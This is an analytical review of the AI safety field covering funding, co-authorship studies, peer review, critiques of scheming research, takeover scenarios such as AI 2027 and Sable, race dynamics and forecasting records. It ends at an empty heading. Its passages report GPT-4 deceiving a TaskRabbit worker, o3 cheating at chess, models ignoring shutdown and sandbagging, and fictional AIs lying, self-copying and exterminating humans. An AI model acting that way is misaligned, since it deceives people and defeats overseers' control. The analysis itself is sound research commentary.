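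How closed the AI safety field looks depends on how it is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. It points out that a field's boundaries affect who works with whom and which experts governments invite. If AI safety means preventing catastrophes from future systems, the field is a small group of people who mostly know each other. Under the paper's definition, it is much larger and includes many of that group's critics.

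American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most independent organisations still rely on donors who often have strong ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers published at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. No other philanthropic donor appears in more than about ten.

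But those conferences accepted about 2,300 safety papers over the period, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of all accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and most of the growth came from outside the old network. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or donor, compared with about 150 of 954 in 2026, though this kind of search misses some links.

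The newcomers mostly study current models. The largest topics are interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment training. Only 34 of the papers are about scheming and deception, and eight are about strategy and forecasting. So technical AI safety is opening up to new researchers, but very few papers at these conferences address the questions closest to superintelligence.

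Researchers and funders are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often in the same few buildings. Transformer uses METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, as an example of how closely they are connected. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's research centre. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked for the funder Coefficient Giving and for a careers service with roots in effective altruism. Christiano went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Academics also marry each other, but those couples don't usually decide who gets grants. People in the field told Transformer that colleagues generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. They may be right, but an outsider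 can't easily check.

The evidence on gender and ethnicity is less specific. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes AI research as a whole as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, but this doesn't show whether safety researchers are more or less varied than other AI researchers. The paper also gives a good example of what a narrow group misses: Western research on fairness has concentrated on race and gender, while caste, religion and 22 official languages also matter in India.

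They also point out that most computer science professors have worked for or taken money from a big technology company. A safety researcher who gave up effective altruist funding for an ordinary academic career might end up depending on a different interested party.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged to be mainly about safety or ethics. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list. The remaining 9.5 percent were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, by adding up their papers.

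Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, is measured here as the share of co-authorship ties between members of the same group. It was 83.1 percent, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random.

To check whether such results could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with randomised versions, called null models. One keeps every co-authorship in place but assigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The other keeps each person's number of co-authors but randomises who those co-authors are. Homophily in the real network was well above what either null model produced, which suggests that the division between safety and ethics helps explain who works with whom.

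They also counted how many steps separate people. Co-authors are one step apart, and you are two steps from your co-authors' other co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher had a connection, against 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The full results look less like a wall between two camps:

| Connected within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
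|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Much of the difference in the table comes from how well connected safety researchers are to each other. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average same-group pair is no longer statistically significant.

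The labels cause a bigger problem. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this can't be right. The network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51.0 percent of them are mixed. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never be co-authors, because any paper they wrote together would make at least one of them mixed. A safety paper would change the ethics author's label, an ethics paper would change the safety author's, and a mixed paper would change both. A calculation that covered only safety-only and ethics-only authors would therefore give 100 percent.

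Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties stay within their own group. For every 100 ties between the groups, that implies 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 percent, are within a group. The numbers fit exactly if everyone belongs to one of the two groups, so the calculation probably assigns researchers who wrote about both subjects to one group or the other. Many of the people in the same-group pairs had written about both.

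The method itself creates some homophily. Co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both their labels, so their labels would tend to match even if people chose co-authors without caring about the subject. Shuffling the labels destroys this match, so the comparison with shuffled labels doesn't correct for it. The 83.1 percent figure therefore probably overstates people's preference for their own side.

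Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But they still lie on 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. The whole network depends on a few prolific people, and the divide between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points.

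The study leaves out preprints, forum posts and company reports, where a good deal of AI safety research appears. Someone who posts only on LessWrong isn't in the network, so the study may understate how isolated the people most worried about superintelligence are. Many of the "safety" authors may have no interest in superintelligence, since the keywords include "testing" and "explainability". Co-authorship also doesn't capture links between people who read and use each other's work. Roytburg and Miller released their code and data when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, so other researchers can try different labels.

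### Publishing without reviewers

Much AI safety research never goes through peer review, in which independent experts read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Researchers gave the publication Transformer sensible reasons for this. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect AGI in two years may not want to spend half of that time polishing papers.

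Other reasons are harder to defend. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that he had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy. Others said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Alignment researchers criticise each other's work, often in detail, on LessWrong and on a more selective site called the AI Alignment Forum. A job in alignment isn't enough to join the Alignment Forum; researchers must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. This is peer review, but existing members choose the peers, and they are unlikely to choose someone who thinks the whole subject is misconceived.

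The main drawback of a closed research community may be duplicated work. Researchers who study how computers process language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, keep rediscovering published methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this topic "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a few people's tastes shaped what a large part of the field works on. His complaint also shows that leading members of the community criticise its funders in public.

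Peer review in computer science works poorly. Unpaid, overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to review papers so often that ICML, one of the main conferences, has condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers of every kind post their papers online first, so most people have seen the important ones before the conference. Safety researchers who publish outside peer review are therefore less unusual than they would be in medicine or physics.

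AI companies also restrict what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who check papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher at the company told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about the downsides. Opening up the AI safety community wouldn't fix this, because the secrecy comes from businesses protecting their interests.

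### A comparison with talking apes

Insularity matters most if it leads researchers to the wrong conclusions. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warned that this could happen in research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers don't want. They wrote from the UK's AI Security Institute, the largest employer in the field.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, hoped for a historic discovery, and wrote down the most impressive moments. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would become an interpreter in the African jungle, recorded and counted every exchange. He found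 that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and was almost entirely requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for ape language research disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on good stories in research on scheming. In a well-known case, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

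Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so, and the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from testers. But you would expect the same result if models were following instructions. In other studies, researchers tell a model both to achieve its goal at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown instruction. The same inconsistency in a harmless task, such as choosing which of two desserts to recommend, would not be considered a threat to humanity.

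Some findings hold up despite these objections. When told to play chess against a powerful program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that as real cheating. They say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. Their paper covers studies published by mid-2025, so it doesn't assess how strong the evidence has become since.

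Their social explanation is that "a small set of overlapping authors" from a close community that already expected superintelligence soon wrote most of these papers. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers had been peer-reviewed. But they didn't count the authors or compare insiders' papers with outsiders' papers on the same subject. Worried people plausibly see scheming too readily, but weak controls are common in new fields, including ones whose members barely know each other.

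A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need good controls. The researcher argued that controls matter less when the aim is to find any failure at all, because one case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone. This is fair as long as readers don't take that one case as evidence of what models usually do. The researcher was less sympathetic to the complaint that these papers talk about models "knowing" and "wanting" things. If a model plays a character with goals, describing those goals may be the clearest way to explain what it does.

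The history of ape-language research is also a little more encouraging than the comparison suggests. Terrace was an enthusiast who worked in the field he undermined, so a community of believers can correct itself if one of its members is willing to tally the data.

### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

The distance between safety researchers and other experts could have a different explanation, which is that the other experts don't know the arguments. The best evidence for this comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of AI experts. It asked about instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Of the experts, 63 percent had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. Among academics the figure was 70 percent. (The survey's abstract says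 that only 21 percent had heard of it, but 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and a few LinkedIn contacts. Only 111 took part. About 9 percent of the participants were safety researchers, most of whom came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also paid for the survey.

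Respondents who knew the term were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion, and the survey's conclusion exaggerates when it calls the link strong.

Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show that ignorance makes people sceptical. People already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work. In such a small sample, a few safety researchers could produce part of the correlation. The experts who answered the survey on AI safety may also differ from the nine in ten who didn't.

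In the survey, some participants read warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, and others read a news article that didn't mention AGI. The reading had no significant effect on opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the warnings should have increased concern. But this is only weak evidence, because the reading took less than five minutes and just 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text.

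Some respondents may also have known the idea without knowing its name. Most didn't recognise the term, but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the typical expert in this sample did not dismiss them.

Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some harder parts of machine learning, such as Markov random fields, which model the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. If most academics don't recognise a basic term from a field more than 20 years old, they may not have been curious, but the field also published much of its work where they wouldn't look, so their unfamiliarity and the field's insularity may be largely the same problem.

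### A proposed code for research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes rules to make the field's claims easier for outsiders to check. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average, while safety researchers have to show that something won't happen, even when somebody is trying to cause it. A system that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time would do very well on most tests but could still cause a catastrophe in the other 0.1 percent.

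Navaie's code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would score papers against it on a three-level scale. Some details could reveal company secrets or help people misuse AI, so the code sets out four levels of disclosure that let researchers have their work checked without publishing everything.

To show that the rules are needed, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 27.8 percent, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common.

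This is too confident. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the interval is valid only if the ten papers fairly represent the field. A new paper also usually can't cite a replication of its own findings, because other people haven't had time to attempt one. A better test would follow papers for a few years after publication and do the same for ordinary machine learning papers, where independent checks are also rare. Navaie plans a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

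If only some researchers adopted the code, they would publish more slowly than their rivals, a serious disadvantage in a field where researchers already find conferences too slow. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and wants conferences, funders and laboratories to apply the rules. Funders may be best placed to do so, because so few of them pay for independent safety research. If Coefficient Giving required its grantees to get outside checks, and paid for those checks, much of the field would have to comply.

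## 2025 to 2026: which futures the scenarios contain

A close-knit community could still imagine a wide range of futures. This became easier to check from 2025, because several authors set out in detail what they expected. A scenario is a story of how the future could go, and its author may mean it as a forecast or only as a way to explore possibilities. Six works cover most of the positions in the debate. They show which futures someone has described, but not how often people imagine each one.

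### Fast endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and one of his co-authors used to work at Yudkowsky's institute. The group wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded the draft and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say their goal is "predictive accuracy".

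In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. At a "progress multiplier" of 10, AI lets researchers improve their algorithms as much in one month as they would in ten months without it. If the cost of training a given model normally halves every year, a multiplier of 100 makes it halve every 3.65 days until the researchers run out of improvements, perhaps after five or ten halvings. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, and superintelligence arrives that December. The authors think the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

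Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September, OpenBrain's safety team suspects that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and an insider leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a committee of officials and company executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

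In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 the AI they built together wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending two votes change, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build safer models, and the United States ends up dominating a world government. Poverty disappears, but the committee still controls the AI, and the story leaves open whether it ever gives up that power.

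Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only one side in this story gains extraordinary powers. He doubts that biological weapons would kill everyone, because a world with such advanced technology should also have much better defences against disease. His objection is fair for a world in which people have AI they can trust, but in the story the AI that would design their defences is planning to kill them.

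Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the same institute, make an argument with fewer steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose exactly what a system ends up wanting. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any strange goal would take the resources people need to live. In their illustrative story, the makers of an AI called Sable set it to work overnight on famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable hides its plans, copies itself onto other computers, spreads a virus that causes cancer and makes itself indispensable to the survivors.

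They don't expect events to follow that story. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far better player, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will be played. They give no date, and the only way they see to avoid losing is an international agreement that stops everyone from building superintelligence.

### Slow endings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect far less dramatic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They treat inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them as separate steps. AI could speed up invention a great deal and still spread slowly, because a hospital, for example, has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners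 likewise gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power. But they think that talk of superintelligence confuses ability with power, and that people can keep control by limiting how much power they give to AI. Their essay therefore mainly argues for expecting a future without superintelligence, rather than describing how superintelligence would turn out. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI had so far been a normal technology, but that strong AGI would not be one if somebody built and deployed it soon.

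Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* allows for futures between these two, in which AI comes to dominate the world over many decades or even centuries and its growth could be spread across a whole economy of machines. The same collection of essays quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel spent years using its chips to design better chips. This was self-improvement of a kind, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. The example shows that a feedback loop need not lead to runaway growth, but Intel still depended on human engineers at every step, and the fast scenarios describe what happens when that dependence ends.

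People could also lose control slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. In the paper's scenario, AI replaces people in these roles, so they lose their leverage over institutions. AI also produces more and more of the culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have no real part. The change is effectively permanent, though it doesn't require any machine to plot against people.

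In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one event causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. She imagines a "perfect storm" of manipulation, attacks on computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Society could survive any of these separately, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed leads to an irreversible collapse.

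### The missing resistance

In both of these slow disasters, people resist very little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls this the main weakness of the gradual accounts. They include feedback between technology and society, but every feedback loop they describe makes the damage worse.

Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička imagines future politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs to it. The split could deepen as some people grow attached to AI companions and others resent being told what to do by a machine.

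Countries could also diverge. The European Union's job protections and welfare states might cushion the shock, and China's government could control both how companies use AI and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely and expects many branching paths. His "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations of superintelligence change society enough to redirect AI. This could happen before superintelligence exists and could prevent it from being built.

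The criticism is right about what the gradual accounts neglect, but the history it cites also supports those accounts, because the Luddites lost. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Rulers have often given in to protesters because they needed workers to go back to work and soldiers to obey. If a state no longer needs either, past revolts are a poor guide, and resistance would have to come early to succeed. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely each branch is, and leaves the question of when each would occur to later research.

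### What the six works leave out

| | Speed | Leading systems | Who controls them | Response of institutions and the public | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Two, one American and one Chinese | A small committee, or nobody | Protests, subpoenas, foreign demands for a pause | Extinction, or abundance under a few people |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sudden, no date | One is enough | Nobody | Too late, unless governments ban it first | Extinction |
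| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Many | The people and organisations that use them | Law, regulation and slow adoption | None |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | Many | People on paper, less and less in practice | Institutions stop needing people | Permanent loss of influence |
| Kasirzadeh | Gradual, then a collapse | Many | Hardly discussed | Institutions weaken | Irreversible collapse |
| Jedlička | Varies by country | Not specified | Companies and states | Organised conflict | Open |

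The authors have different aims. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer a forecast, although their happier ending is closer to an exercise because, they say, it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about what will happen if nobody stops the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor combine a forecast with advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a warning about where present incentives lead. Kasirzadeh's storm scenario is an exercise that shows how one kind of risk could work, and Jedlička's paper is a criticism that sketches possibilities without estimating their probabilities.

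Müller and Spielkamp's criticism that the community neglects the slow path to disaster is out of date. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a path, and David Krueger, a well-known AI safety researcher, co-wrote it. Amadori and colleagues also treat "gradually handing over" control as one of the standard routes to catastrophe among people who fear extinction.

The columns on control and public response contain less. In *AI 2027*, public anger helps to swing the vote in the happier ending, but ordinary people only put pressure on a committee they didn't choose, and Europe, Africa and South America play little part. No row describes people deciding together what they want a superintelligence to do, or a world that permanently gives up superintelligence and flourishes without it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt its development, but in their book they mainly explain why it should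 stop.

The team behind *AI 2027*, now called the AI Futures Project, has filled some of the gaps itself. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins with a four-way race that includes three dominant companies in the United States. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes the future it would like. In that future, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. People spend about a decade solving alignment and spreading power widely, while keeping their decisions reversible.

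Even this cautious future is extreme by most people's standards. The economy doubles roughly every year, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and superintelligence still arrives in 2040. The plan gives politics a larger role than *AI 2027* did, but its aim is to reach superintelligence safely. The criticism that the community rarely describes a good future without superintelligence therefore still has some merit.

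A published scenario can still have little influence. Millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, read *AI 2027*, and none of the slow scenarios has had an audience like that. Vinding suggests that people who work on AI risk repeat one kind of story until they stop thinking about the others, even though hardly anyone would explicitly reject the alternatives. This version of the claim that the debate has narrowed is more plausible than the charge that nobody has thought of the alternatives.

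### When a prediction causes a race

The claim that countries are racing to build superintelligence could become what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Officials and investors believe that a race is under way, so they pay for more researchers and data centres. Their rivals notice and spend more too. Each side then points to the other's spending as proof that it was right.

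Bostrom's premise that one system can gain a decisive lead drives this loop. In Amadori and colleagues' version, even a small head start would eventually let the leader disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Anyone who believes this will find coming second intolerable, so even a rumour about a rival is a reason to speed up. O'Sullivan writes that companies in this position come to see speed as safe and caution as reckless.

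A simple model shows when such a belief sustains itself. Suppose two countries each spend $10 billion a year on AI, plus half of what they think the other spends. If both are well informed, each settles at $20 billion. Now suppose the first country wrongly believes that the second spends $60 billion:

- The first country spends 10 + 60/2 = $40 billion.
- The second sees this and spends 10 + 40/2 = $30 billion.
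- The first sees the true figure and cuts back to 10 + 30/2 = $25 billion.

The false belief has become partly true, because the second country's spending has risen from $20 billion to $30 billion. But the error then fades, and both countries gradually return to $20 billion. The error lasts only if something prevents them from learning the truth, if they can't undo what they have done, or if they react more strongly. If each country tried to spend $10 billion more than the other, they would never reach a level at which both could stop. Research is hard to undo because discoveries remain after budgets are cut.

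In a real case from the Cold War, American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. The Americans still built about a thousand of their own, and the Soviets later caught up. Someone looking only at the arsenals of 1970 might have concluded that the warnings had been right.

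*AI 2027* contains the same loop. China's leader commits to a huge AI programme after hawks warn him that he can't ignore the race, and OpenBrain's strongest argument for continuing to use Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that slowing down is the better choice, but readers can draw a different lesson. In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* he had read the scenario. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* mentions the worry that dramatic timelines might encourage "reckless acceleration".

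To tell whether a forecast helped cause a race or the race would have happened anyway, historians could check whether rivals had committed their money before the warnings spread, and whether their budgets and minutes mention a race or only profits. They could also compare governments that believed in the race with governments that didn't. Technical results are better evidence than spending, because believing in a race can lead people to fund a data centre but can't make a bad training method work.

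So far the evidence supports both explanations. Belief clearly played a part, since OpenAI's founders started their laboratory partly because they feared what others would build. But ChatGPT's success also gave every large technology company a commercial reason to compete. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. That competition is real, whatever started it. It is much less clear whether China and the United States would be competing as hard if nobody had told them they were in a race.

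Predictions can also affect whether they come true. *AI 2027* could turn out wrong because its warning worked, if it frightened governments into agreeing to a slowdown. Its authors now want what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries make progress slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Predictions of slow progress could help to bring it about, because officials who believe that AI is a normal technology may regulate it like one, which would help to slow its spread.

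### What other forecasters expect

Other groups have given very different odds. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events over a year or two, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. They argued in teams for months, and the organisers paid for persuasive reasoning. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the median answers for the period up to 2100:

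| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups, which suggests that the sceptics' doubts weren't just due to unfamiliarity with the case for AI risk.

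The institute has since asked when an AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, published by the Irish Examiner in January, gives 2034 as the updated *AI 2027* forecast for full superintelligence, a harder milestone. The institute polled its panel in April and May, so the answers don't reflect the mathematical results of the following autumn.

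People inside the companies expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compares its August polls of its own staff and of American adults. Of the employees who replied, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how quickly it would improve. Anthropic's staff know more about models in development. They often joined because they already expected AI to be important, and many own shares in the company.

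These surveys show that the community's odds and dates are unusual, but they provide little evidence about whether its range of futures is narrow, because the organisers chose the outcomes. A superforecaster could put the probability of extinction at 0.38 percent, but couldn't add a future that the questionnaire left out. To find missing futures, somebody would have to ask economists, trade unionists or farmers an open-ended question.

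### The track record

People in the AI safety community expected fast progress earlier than most. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a scenario that anticipated training runs costing $100 million, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and models that reason in steps before they answer. The 2021 scenario also got many things wrong, as *AI 2027* acknowledges.

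In early 2022 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave at most 8 percent. In that summer's forecasting tournament, the median expert said 8.6 percent and the median superforecaster 2.3 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky came closest, though he too had thought it unlikely, and Christiano did no better than the typical expert outside the community.

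Some sceptics did worse. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. ChatGPT could explain this within a year. That March the psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that models would keep making things up for some time, but progress didn't stop. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

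*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate so far. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

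The authors graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result, and an independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, now checks the same claims. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review that also grades its own forecasts, counts 33 of its 69 forecasts since 2018 as hits and 13 as partly right. The questions differ too much to rank the two, but both made mistakes. Other forecasters also made errors in both directions about 2025. Respondents to a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were too optimistic about the same coding test and expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

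In February the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, but that judgment may already be out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The two figures measure different things, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October. Still, there is now some evidence that AI can speed up its own development, as the fast scenarios assume.

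Predicting AI's capabilities correctly doesn't show that a forecaster can also predict its effects on society. Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores, but they have no similar trend for predicting whether a government will seize a company or a population will revolt. The record on social outcomes is short and mixed. An *AI 2027* co-author has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than people feared. In the scenario, China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026, yet Moonshot and Alibaba were still releasing competing models that autumn.

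The most important claims haven't been tested. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades the predictions in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name. It lists a government AGI project as open, and the intelligence explosion and decisive military advantage as pending. The main claims in Sable's story are also untested. AI has now helped to solve the problem that Sable's makers gave it, but this shows only that the story was right about mathematics.

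Most of the sceptics' social predictions are also unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it does, their view that people can keep control of AI will look much weaker.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the most accurate short-term forecasters in its 2022 tournament were also more worried about extinction. It found little relationship between people's accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress.

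## 2025 to 2026: politicians, churches and unions join the debate

The scenarios and forecasts came almost entirely from people who work on AI or on predicting the future. From October 2025, people with very different jobs joined the debate, including evangelical pastors, trade unionists, actors and a pope. New participants do not necessarily bring new ideas, so for each event it matters both whether new people spoke and whether they raised outcomes that the earlier debate had neglected, such as the loss of work or the effect on families.

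### The Statement on Superintelligence

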